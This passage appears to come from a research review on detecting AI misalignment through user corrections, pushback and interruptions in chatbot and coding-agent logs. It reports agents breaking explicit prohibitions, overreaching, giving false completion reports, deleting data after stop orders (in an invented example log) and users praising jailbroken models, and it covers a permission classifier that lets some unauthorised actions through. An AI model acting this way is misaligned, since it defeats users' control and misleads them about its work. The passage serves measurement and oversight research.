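The last of these is the closest to misalignment, and it is rare. Some disobedience is probably labelled "revision", because a user whose instruction was ignored may ask for the work again. But a user who liked a poem and wants a darker ending also asks for a revision. The rubric also includes a judgement about fault. To mark an expectation as unrealistic, the annotator has to know what the model could have done, which is the hard part of separating misalignment from inability.

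Annotators found dissatisfaction harder to recognise than satisfaction, and their agreement was lower for it (a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.70). GPT-4o also missed more dissatisfaction than satisfaction. It found only 48% of the messages that annotators had marked as dissatisfied, though 83% of those it flagged were correct. For satisfied messages, precision and recall were both about 73%.

The rubric is better for collecting examples than for measuring how often users object. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations, or about 9%, but the true figure under the same definition is likely to be considerably higher. To compare two models, a researcher would also need to know that GPT-4o misses the same share of objections to each, which can't be determined from a single overall recall figure.

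### Prompting a language model to find feedback

Researchers can also describe the feedback types to a language model and ask it to find them in the logs. This method looks for what the user does, unlike the rubric method, which also uses a language model but looks for signs of how the user feels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral the five feedback types with short examples. The model had to quote the words that contained the feedback, and a program discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 that the annotator had marked. Its precision was 0.43 and its recall 0.58. When a match also had to have the right type, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. The model never used the label for pointing out an error without correcting it.

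The researchers then ran the detector on 334,319 conversations and obtained 173,859 pieces of feedback. In the earlier test, the detector had marked 134 passages while the annotator found 101. If it overcounted by the same factor throughout, the real number would be about 131,000. This rough adjustment corrects only the total, and the annotator would still have rejected or marked differently more than half of the individual examples, which matters for anyone reading them as evidence of misbehaviour. Don-Yehiya and her colleagues thought many of the false alarms were debatable, and expected the examples to be useful for training despite the errors.

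Liu and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly. The earlier labels covered only the messages that contained feedback, so they couldn't be used to test a detector on other messages. The three researchers therefore labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled the same conversations for about half of the set, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 with two labels, 0.74 with three and 0.60 with six. People can apparently apply the scheme fairly consistently, although they agree less about the exact type of feedback.

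The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the detector, with a new prompt that included worked examples. They first gave it short excerpts, each containing a request, the response and the user's next message. They then gave it whole conversations and asked it to label every message.

| Measure | Short excerpts | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when choosing between feedback and none | 81% | 42% |
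| Precision for any feedback | 100% | 61% |
| Recall for any feedback | 69% | 36% |
| Correct when choosing among three labels | 60% | 55% |
| Correct when choosing among six labels | 47% | 49% |

The fall from 81% to 42% probably overstates the difference. Anyone who correctly chooses among positive, negative and none has also correctly decided whether there is feedback, so the two-label score for whole conversations should be at least as high as the three-label score of 55%. It is lower, so the researchers can't have calculated the two scores in the same way.

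The three-label results still show a serious problem with false positives in whole conversations. For negative feedback, recall was similar on excerpts (56%) and whole conversations (58%), but precision fell from 69% to 30%. About seven in ten of the objections that GPT-4o-mini reported in whole conversations were not objections according to the human labels. Excerpts narrow down where a detector has to look. In a whole conversation, it also has to avoid flagging all the messages in which the user is just continuing the task, and a test on excerpts is weak evidence of how well it does that.

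### Newer judges

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and more recent models are much more capable, but newer evidence suggests that a better model solves only part of the problem. In the SWE-chat study of coding sessions, the judges matched about four in five human labels for pushback. This is much better than the chat results, but coding sessions may be easier to label because programmers often say plainly that something still doesn't work.

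Automated ratings of user satisfaction have been less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had people score overall satisfaction in 112 programming conversations, then had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o do the same. The models tended to give higher scores. The method from which WildFeedback took its rubric also gave skewed scores on these conversations, perhaps because criteria drawn from one set of users don't suit another.

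Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used a stricter test, comparing judges with scores that the users themselves had given. In 6,474 turns of Chinese conversations about tasks such as travel and recipe planning, 90 users had rated each response from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or below counted as dissatisfied. The researchers measured detection with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* so that a low value for either pulls the result down:

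F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

General-purpose judges based on the open model Qwen3-8B had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.30 at detecting turns where the user was dissatisfied. Giving the judge a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations raised the score to 0.37. On a smaller group of 20 users, replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the score only from 0.405 to 0.416.

These judges had a harder job than a correction detector because they had to predict the user's reaction without seeing the user's next message, which a correction detector reads. Their low scores are therefore an argument for using corrections. The same answer can please one user and disappoint another, and a judge that reads only the answer has little way of knowing which. Users often reveal their reaction in their next message.

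### How often feedback appears

Liu and her colleagues report that more than half of the later user messages in their conversations contained feedback. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards did. Nearly all of the feedback was negative.

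The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and her colleagues had already found feedback. This guaranteed a high rate, so the rate doesn't show that chatbots usually fail. The researchers also defined negative feedback very broadly. When one user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", they classed the request to continue as negative. Long conversations may contain more objections partly because users stop writing once they get what they want. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming chats, where bug fixing made up 12–15% of the work in conversations of two to four turns and about a quarter in those of five or six.

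Liu and her colleagues found feedback in the second message of 88% of their WildChat conversations, while Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction anywhere in only 9% of theirs, also from WildChat. Even if GPT-4o missed half of the dissatisfied messages, that would explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it must come from how each group defined what it was counting, and perhaps some from chance, since one of the samples had only 34 conversations.

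### What users object to and what they praise

Users might object for reasons that have little to do with a bad answer, such as the model refusing an improper request or the request being too vague to answer well. Liu and colleagues looked for both. They took 1,000 exchanges that had led to negative feedback, 1,000 that had led to positive feedback and 1,000 random ones from each of the two collections.

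Refusals were too rare to explain much. They made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about equally common whether the user then objected, praised the model or did neither.

Request quality mattered in one collection but not the other. The researchers scored requests with an existing method that checks for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expertise.

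| Average quality of the request | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Followed by negative feedback | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Followed by positive feedback | 0.18 | 0.33 |

LMSYS users objected more often after lower-quality requests, so some of their objections may reflect an unclear question. WildChat showed no such difference. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models, often with odd or badly defined tests, whereas WildChat users mostly had ordinary tasks to do. This is a reason to prefer logs like WildChat when using corrections to measure a system's behaviour.

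Liu and her colleagues conclude that most negative feedback results from unsatisfactory answers. Their checks make refusals an unlikely explanation, but they don't distinguish answers a model could have improved from answers it couldn't. They also sorted the exchanges into groups with their automatic detector, whose many errors would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

The researchers scored users' requests with Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read the examples, they found that users tended to praise a model when it answered an improper request instead of refusing. Praised requests in LMSYS had a very low quality score because many came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and who encouraged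 it when it began to give in.

When misalignment means departing from the developer's rules, this kind of feedback is misleading, because the user is pleased that the model misbehaved and would have objected if it had behaved properly. The differences in toxicity were small, so this probably affects only a minority of conversations, but they include some that a developer would most want to find. Liu and her colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback when they later trained models, with mixed results.

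## Classifying what developers correct in coding agents

Unlike an ordinary chat log, a coding agent's log also records its actions, such as the files it edited and the commands it ran, so an analyst can sometimes check a programmer's complaint against them. Two large studies from 2026 classify the complaints in such logs. SWE-chat uses an LLM judge to label single messages, while Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for whole episodes in which something went wrong.

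### Pushback in SWE-chat

SWE-chat's sessions come from programmers who use Entire, an open-source tool that records their work with coding agents. Entire saves each transcript in the project's repository (the store of its files and their history) and links it to the resulting commit (a saved set of code changes). Baumann and colleagues search the code-hosting site GitHub for public repositories that contain these transcripts and download them. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from the repository for Entire itself.

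When a user halts the agent mid-task, the log records the interruption. For every other prompt, the judge reads the session up to that point and chooses one of four labels.

| Label | What the user does | Example in the judge's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing context, points out an error or changes direction | "you changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead | "undo that" |
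| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "same error, try again" |
| No pushback | Carries on with the work | "change the button color to blue" |

Two people independently assigned one of these four labels to each of 90 messages, and they agreed on 80. The judge, a small open model, agreed with people less often.

Baumann and colleagues calculated the rates for Claude Code sessions only. Users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent had written nearly all of the committed code or none of it. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

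The 45.7% figure is approximate, because the judge was wrong about whether there was any pushback in 21 of its 100 test messages. Its rate for that sample could be up to 21 points too high or too low, depending on how far false alarms and misses cancelled out.

The judge is also instructed to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if a message contains words such as "undo", "wrong" or "broken". This can lead it to mistake a feature request, such as "add an undo button", for a correction. It can also miss a correction that contains none of these words, such as "make the button blue" from a programmer who had already asked for blue.

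The 50.2% figure includes corrections developers made because they changed their minds, so it measures how much steering agents need. Misalignment accounts for an unknown part of that steering.

Sessions can succeed even when users push back often. Another judge rated how well each session met the user's requests and gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100. These scores are rough, because people agreed only moderately when they rated sessions themselves.

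It is just as easy to read too much into a lack of pushback. A Stanford database republishes Baumann and colleagues' labels as a score, with 0 for a response the user pushed back on and 1 for a response the user "accepted". A programmer who rewrites the agent's code by hand without objecting would be recorded as having accepted it.

Different labels produce quite different rates. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, classified 74,998 messages that programmers sent to assistants built into code editors. Of these, 7.21% redirected the assistant because its output ran but wasn't what the user wanted, and 24.00% reported that something was broken. A message could have both labels, so together they cover at most about 31% of messages, well below SWE-chat's 46%. The two studies differ in their products and users, and also in their categories. *Programming by Chat* has a separate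 label for adjusting or refining code, which applied to another quarter of messages, and SWE-chat's judge might have counted some of those messages as corrections.

### From sessions to episodes

Labelling messages one at a time makes it hard to count problems, because a programmer who complains three times about one bug produces three failure reports. Tang and colleagues instead looked for episodes, each with its own instruction or intention, the agent's departure from it, and the developer's objection.

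The study combined two collections of coding sessions. The first came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding assistants as text files in the project's folder. Some programmers publish these files on GitHub with their code, and the published files supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, mostly from editors such as Cursor. The second collection, an early release of SWE-chat, added 5,785 sessions in which programmers worked with an agent from the command line. The 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 repositories.

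GPT-5.4 then analysed them in three passes:

1. **Extraction.** The model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each episode it wrote a description, quoted the relevant messages and stated its confidence. The researchers dropped the low-confidence records, which left 29,896.
2. **Validation.** The model went through the records again, this time with only the description and quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported the claim. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%.
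3. **Labelling.** The model classified each remaining episode by its form, cause, damage and resolution.

The researchers added the second pass after reading 100 extracted records and finding two recurring kinds of false positive. Sometimes GPT-5.4 had applied its own idea of good behaviour, for example by criticising an agent for not asking first when the programmer hadn't minded. In other cases it had blamed the agent for something that couldn't be verified from the log. For example, an agent might say it would update a file, and GPT-5.4 would conclude that it never did, although the tool may not have saved the edit in the transcript. The first kind made up 42% of the rejected records, and the second made up 58%.

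Two experts checked 200 of the validated records. Every quotation appeared in the original session, and the experts judged 93% of the records to be genuine episodes. To find out what the model had missed, two people rated its coverage of 30 sessions from 0 (it missed valid episodes) to 2 (it captured them all). The average rating was 1.77, which suggests good coverage, but the ratings apply to whole sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how many episodes the model missed.

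The total depends heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions for the second pass. When they removed the descriptions of eight common errors, the share of records kept in their test rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the extra records and found that 27 were false positives, so the longer instructions were clearly better. But a research group that used the shorter ones would have reported about a third more misalignment from the same logs.

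Shortening the transcripts could also have affected the result. To make long sessions manageable, the researchers kept users' messages in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns. When they tested 30 sessions with and without these cuts, 81.8% of the episodes appeared in both runs.

The labels vary in quality. The researchers compared GPT-5.4's labels with those that two people had agreed on after discussion. They used 100 episodes for most questions, and about 30 for the questions of where the damage occurred and who fixed the problem.

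| Question about the episode | The two people agreed at first | GPT-5.4 matched their final label |
|---|---|---|
| What form did the problem take? | 79% | 84% |
| What caused it? | 65% | 72% |
| How severe was the damage? | 71% | 64% |
| Where was the damage? | 76% | 86% |
| Does the log show that it was resolved? | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it? | 85% | 88% |

As a further check, the researchers repeated all three passes on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. It found 362 valid episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and the two models produced similar distributions of forms. The similar totals make it less likely that the results are a quirk of one model, though the two models may have found different episodes.

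### Seven forms of misalignment

The researchers developed the categories from the episodes and revised them over three rounds. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | The programmer wanted a minimal change that would allow empty values in one database column. The agent expanded it into a full migration process. |
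| Misread intent | 26.95% | The programmer asked for pagination. The agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, and the programmer asked how to get to the next page. |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent said that all ten parts of a task were in place. The programmer tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The programmer asked for more tests. The agent wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the code correctly gave 1936. |
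| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blamed outdated settings for a failed build and said the files named in the error didn't exist. The next build failed in the same files. |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The programmer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format of the presentation, which the programmer wanted in landscape. |
| Execution error | 2.87% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the programmer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, doesn't accept. |

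Three of these categories don't fit the usual meaning of misalignment well. An agent that writes a faulty test, misdiagnoses a build failure or uses the wrong symbol has usually tried to do what the programmer wanted and made a mistake. These are capability failures unless evidence shows the agent could have done better. Misread intent is a mixed category because the programmer had left an important part of the request open in 44% of those episodes.

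Violated constraints are the best candidates for misalignment, because the programmer had told the agent what it must or must not do, and many of these instructions were easy to follow. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the programmer told them to stop, and others marked tasks as done without the approval the programmer required.

This category's boundary is less firm than its name suggests. The labelling instructions reserve it for constraints that the programmer stated literally, but the paper's full example is an agent that repeatedly changed a cloud login service's settings in ways that destroyed, or threatened to destroy, existing user accounts. According to GPT-5.4's description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. The agent behaved badly, but the quoted messages don't include an earlier instruction that it broke.

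Inaccurate self-reports often accompany other problems. In 28% of them, the agent also violated a constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. Overreach occurs with misread intent in 39% of cases. The slide example has both labels because the agent mistook a question for a request for a change and guessed wrong about which format the programmer wanted.

A survey of programmers gives some outside support for these categories. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of respondents said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. These percentages count programmers, while the log study counts episodes, so a problem that almost every programmer has met can still account for few episodes.

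### Causes the log can't reveal

Whether an episode is misalignment or inability depends on its cause, which is also one of the hardest things to label.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction, for no more specific reason | 36.49% |
| Unknown | 26.85% |
| The request was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.11% |
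| The agent chose to do more than the programmer asked | 9.47% |
| The agent lost track of something said earlier | 4.30% |
| The agent's usual practice overrode a stated preference | 2.44% |

The most common cause label explains little. GPT-5.4 was told to use it when an agent had not complied with a clear instruction and the log showed no sign of confusion, forgetting or any other cause. It applied the label to 74% of violated constraints, where the label only restates that the agent didn't follow the instruction. Episodes with this label or an unknown cause make up roughly six in ten of the total.

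GPT-5.4 marked the cause as unknown in about half of the faulty implementations and 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. An agent may say that its tests passed because it misread their output, because it assumed they would pass, or because it gave a reassuring report despite evidence against it. These explanations differ greatly in seriousness, but the programmer replies "it still fails" in each case. Tang and colleagues suggest logging more about the state of the project, which would help establish what evidence the agent had when it made the claim.

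### What the episodes cost

GPT-5.4 classified 90.50% of episodes as ones where the programmer lost only effort or trust, with no damage to code or systems, and 8.44% as ones where the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. They include the lost user accounts, a release that an agent finalised without the programmer's confirmation, and an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. Five of the eleven affected something outside the project, such as a live online service.

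GPT-5.4 did worst on severity, where its labels matched the human ones for only 64 of the 100 test episodes, and this weakens the 90.50% figure. If it labelled about 90 of the test episodes as costing only effort or trust, as it did in the full set, the two people must have chosen a different label for at least 26 of those 90. The paper doesn't report whether they saw more damage or less. In the comparison on 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 differed mainly over whether an episode had caused reversible damage or none, and GPT-5.4 was more conservative. Both models rarely labelled damage as hard to reverse, but the paper puts the upper limit for that result at 2%, almost 30 times GPT-5.4's figure for the full set.

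Correcting an agent can take considerable effort even when nothing breaks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) followed up 286 cases from the self-reporting category in which the user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Resolving the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. In one case in ten, it took more than 32 minutes of agent time. These figures exclude the time programmers spent reading, testing and typing between the agent's responses.

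In one of these cases, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, and the programmer noticed only because the original pull request still showed conflicts. An analyst would reasonably classify the harm as wasted effort only, though it might have been worse if the programmer had not looked.

### Editors and the command line

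Programmers who work in an editor usually watch the agent closely, while those who use the command line tend to give it larger tasks. Tang and colleagues found different problems in the two settings.

| Measure | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median user turns per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per user turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Episodes with a violated constraint | 32% | 49% |
| Episodes with a faulty implementation | 23% | 8% |
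| Episodes with an ambiguous or incomplete request | 18% | 11% |
| Damage that reached the wider project | 13% | 31% |
| Damage that reached outside systems | 2% | 8% |

The last two rows are shares of the episodes in which the agent did some damage. Command-line agents more often publish code, change a project's history or call outside services, so their errors can spread further.

Violated constraints were less frequent on the command line than in editors, at roughly 2.5 versus 4.3 per 100 user turns. These rates are the share of episodes that involved violated constraints multiplied by the number of episodes per turn, which was far lower on the command line. Violated constraints make up half of command-line episodes, a higher share than in editors, largely because there were fewer complaints about other things, especially faulty code.

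The researchers caution that the two groups also differ in which agents people used and what they used them for. They repeated the comparison within the SpecStory sessions, so both groups came from the same source. The differences remained but were somewhat smaller for violated constraints and faulty code, so the way the two tools collect sessions probably doesn't explain the whole result. The repeated comparison still can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the agent, and SpecStory's files don't record which model was running.

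The command-line rate is also far below the pushback rate in SWE-chat, even though about 69% of the command-line sessions came from that dataset. Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 user turns. Baumann and colleagues had counted pushback or an interruption in 44% of turns in the early SWE-chat release that Tang's team used.

Several differences in method help explain this gap. One episode can contain many objections, and Tang and colleagues discarded records with weak evidence. They also required a departure from something the programmer had already asked for or visibly intended, which should exclude changes of mind. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, so one rate can't be converted into the other. Depending on the method, similar logs could lead to a headline that half of all turns show misalignment or that a twentieth do.

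### Changes over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about 8 per 1,000 user turns each month. Better models may explain the decline, but the mix of sessions also changed. Command-line sessions, which have less than half the episode rate of editor sessions, became more common in the later months. That shift would lower the overall rate even if no agent had improved. The researchers repeated their analysis of the individual forms separately for each setting, but they report no such check for the overall rate.

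The mix of episodes also changed over time, with wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations making up a smaller share, and violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports a larger one. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident reports of completion more than following instructions and reporting honestly.

The share of violated constraints rose by a statistically significant amount both in editors and on the command line. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but not significantly, so its overall growth could partly reflect the move to the command line, where such reports are more common. A share can also grow while the number of cases falls. For example, if the total dropped from 100 episodes to 50 while the share of violated constraints rose from 30% to 40%, the number of violated constraints would fall from 30 to 20.

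Episodes also cluster within projects. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository contained another 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Execution errors were especially likely to recur, perhaps because nobody fixed the faulty path or setting behind them. Episodes may also cluster because some programmers object more than others. Two-thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat*, which used the same kind of SpecStory files, had a single contributor, so consecutive sessions often involve the same person.

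### When the objection is part of the definition

Tang and colleagues count only misalignment that a programmer objected to, and they told GPT-5.4 not to infer problems that the programmer had dealt with silently. Their study therefore can't test whether pushback is a reliable sign of misalignment.

Such a test would require knowing how often users object when an agent has misbehaved and how often they object when it hasn't. In this study, the first figure is close to 100% by definition. The second is unknown because the researchers didn't label objections outside their episodes. It can't be inferred from the precision of 0.93, which measures how often the records fit the definition, because a record can fit even if the user's complaint was mistaken.

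Under this definition, GPT-5.4 rejected about 5,300 records because the programmer had shown no objection to the agent's unrequested action, reading of the request or style of working. Many were probably harmless actions that the programmer was happy with. Others may have been real departures from the programmer's instructions that the programmer missed or tolerated. Checking a sample of these records against the programmers' earlier instructions would be a direct way to find out.

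The definition also affects the finding that agents rarely fix their own misalignment. The log shows a resolution in 1,504 episodes (9.33%), partly because people report failures more readily than they confirm successes. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%, and programmers took over in the rest.

Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that safety depends on programmers' oversight. That may be true, but an agent that notices and fixes its own error before the programmer comments will usually not produce an episode. The 45 self-corrected episodes are the few that passed the filter. The percentage therefore describes how problems end once a programmer has complained, not how often agents catch their own mistakes.

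Errors that programmers don't mention also distort the ranking of the seven forms. The researchers acknowledge that programmers are likely to say something when an agent breaks an instruction or goes too far, but may fix a small coding error in the editor without telling the agent. This may be part of the reason violated constraints head the list.

The data also largely exclude private projects and company code, because both tools attract early adopters who are willing to publish their conversations. SWE-chat probably misses some of the strongest rejections too, because a programmer who abandons the agent's work entirely may never commit it, and the transcript then isn't published. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this selection by collecting 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents without asking programmers to opt in. It includes failed runs, but it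 too covers only public repositories.

An independent measure has to assess the agent's conduct whether or not anyone complained, as judge-based counts of misbehaviour in SWE-chat do. Yang and colleagues did this by hand for one of the seven forms, self-reporting, starting with episodes in which the agent had admitted its error. An admission is weak proof because language models sometimes accept mistaken challenges, so they compared each claim with the record of the agent's work. They found a specific discrepancy in 339 of 395 claims and left the other 56 unresolved because the record was too incomplete.

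They then took a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and checked 435 work reports against what the agent had done before writing them. The labels did not depend on the user's reaction. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

This standard is stricter than asking whether the work succeeded. One agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button, a difference that some users would not mention. Yang and colleagues also built a detector with GPT-6 Astra, which was given only the report and the work that preceded it. The detector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Comparing the 162 reports with the users' next messages would show how often programmers challenge false claims and which ones they let pass.

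## Interruptions and stop instructions that have to be repeated

Tang and colleagues found violated constraints in 38% of the episodes they collected, but the log seldom showed why the agent had broken the rule. The evidence is stronger when the user has to repeat a prohibition, because the log then contains the rule, the act that broke it and the complaint, in that order. For example, a programmer might write "don't touch the database", see the agent change the database, and reply "I said don't touch the database."

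This sequence largely rules out the innocent causes of an ordinary correction. The programmer wasn't vague about the database and didn't change their mind, since the second message repeats the request in the first. The agent could probably have complied, since it only had to leave the database alone.

### What else can cause a repeat

A user may have to repeat a prohibition because the model no longer has access to it, not because the model disregarded it. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. This step, known as compaction, can drop a prohibition that still appears in the log the analyst reads.

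Instructions can also conflict. A user might forbid database changes and later ask for a feature that needs one, or a settings file might tell the agent to act without asking. Judging what a user has allowed is hard to automate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's messages and blocks dangerous ones that the user hasn't authorised. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly classed something the user had said as permission.

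Sometimes the action is already under way when the user objects. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can control through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Its *Steering queue* explains that a new message doesn't interrupt a tool call, such as a command, that is already running.

A stop instruction may also reach the model too late. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists several ways to handle messages that arrive while the agent is working, including passing them to the model once the current tool calls finish and holding them until the whole run ends. With the second setting, a user could write "please don't delete anything" ten times before the model receives any of those messages.

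A user who can't stop an agent has a serious problem whatever the cause, but a model can't disobey a message it hasn't received. A count of repeated stop instructions therefore measures how well people can control the whole system, and only some of the repeats are evidence about the model. Analysts could distinguish more of these cases if logs recorded when each message reached the model and what was in its context at that point.

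### Three ways to count

An analyst can measure repeated prohibitions with three figures:

- **Share of prohibitions given again:** the number of prohibitions that the user had to repeat after the agent broke them, divided by the number the user gave.
- **Repeats before compliance:** how many times the user gave a prohibition again before the agent kept to it.
- **Actions after the first stop:** how many forbidden actions the agent began after the user first ordered it to stop.

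In this invented log, a programmer is adding discount codes to the shop's website.

| Time | Event | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The programmer forbids the agent to change the database or publish the site. | Two prohibitions |
| 2:06 | The agent adds a column to the database. | First breach |
| 2:07 | The programmer writes "I said don't change the database." | First repeat |
| 2:10 | The agent starts copying old orders into a new database table. | Second breach |
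| 2:11 | The programmer writes "Stop, no database changes." | Second repeat and first order to stop |
| 2:12 | The copying finishes, and the agent deletes the original orders. | One forbidden action after the order to stop |
| 2:13 | The programmer writes "STOP." | Third repeat |
| 2:14 | The agent halts. | Compliance |

The programmer had to repeat one of the two prohibitions, so the share is 50%. The programmer repeated it three times before the agent complied, and the agent took one forbidden action after the first stop. The copying doesn't count towards the last figure, because the agent had started it before the programmer wrote "Stop". If the analyst counted from the first repeat at 2:07 instead, the figure would be two, so a study has to state which message it counts from.

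None of these figures measures how much harm the agent did. They would be the same if the agent had renamed a column at 2:12 instead of deleting the shop's orders.

The share also depends on what users choose to forbid. The agent in this log may never have had a reason to publish the site, and a rule that doesn't get in the way of the task is easy to keep. If users added more such rules, the share would fall without any change in the agent's behaviour. The share will be too high if a judge counts reminders as repeats, because a user who writes "remember, no database changes" before anything has gone wrong isn't reporting a breach.

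The number of repeats depends partly on the user's patience, since some users give up after one attempt and others keep trying. If a session ends after three repeats and the AI still hasn't complied, the analyst should record "at least three" repeats, not "three", because the user might have needed more.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems in controlled tests, where they set the limits themselves. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that agents exceeded the authority users had granted them in 19.2% of cases, across thousands of test runs by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University. This rate doesn't measure how often users have to repeat themselves, because an agent can exceed its authority without breaking an explicit prohibition, and a user may not notice.

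Software can also count repeated refusals during a session and act on the count. In Claude Code's auto mode, the blocking program refuses an action on the user's behalf and instructs the agent to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

Interruptions are easier to count than repeated instructions because the log records that the user halted the agent, so no judge has to interpret a message. But they are weaker evidence of misalignment, since people stop an agent for many reasons.

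Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of these reasons. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the API that other companies use to build Anthropic's models into their software. The interruption figures come only from Claude Code, because Anthropic couldn't reliably link the API requests into sessions. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

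People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, close to the 4.5% in SWE-chat. More experienced users did so in around 9%. They were also more likely to let Claude run without approving any individual action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Both trends are based on users who signed up after 19 September 2025.

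By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so a new user can refuse an unwanted change before it happens. An experienced user who has turned these requests off has to interrupt instead. The same mistake can therefore appear as a refusal in one log and an interruption in another, so the higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't mean that Claude behaved worse for them. Counting only interruptions would miss the refusals, though users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

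Anthropic also had Claude work out why users had interrupted, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
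| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the top row (32%) clearly involves corrections, and it also includes cases where the user had left out something the agent needed to know. The 17% category may include some overreach, but it also covers agents that were just slow. The five reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic doesn't list the rest.

If the 32% applied equally to experienced users, they would interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03). This estimate is rough because the study doesn't break the reasons down by experience. The researchers also couldn't read the conversations to check Claude's labels because of privacy restrictions, though they tested its classifications on internal data where they could.

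Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked questions, which it did in about 3% of turns. The difference could come from the users, their tasks or how each study defined a question.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But more experienced users interrupt more often, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so the overall interruption rate could fall simply because more users were new.

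### The Replit database

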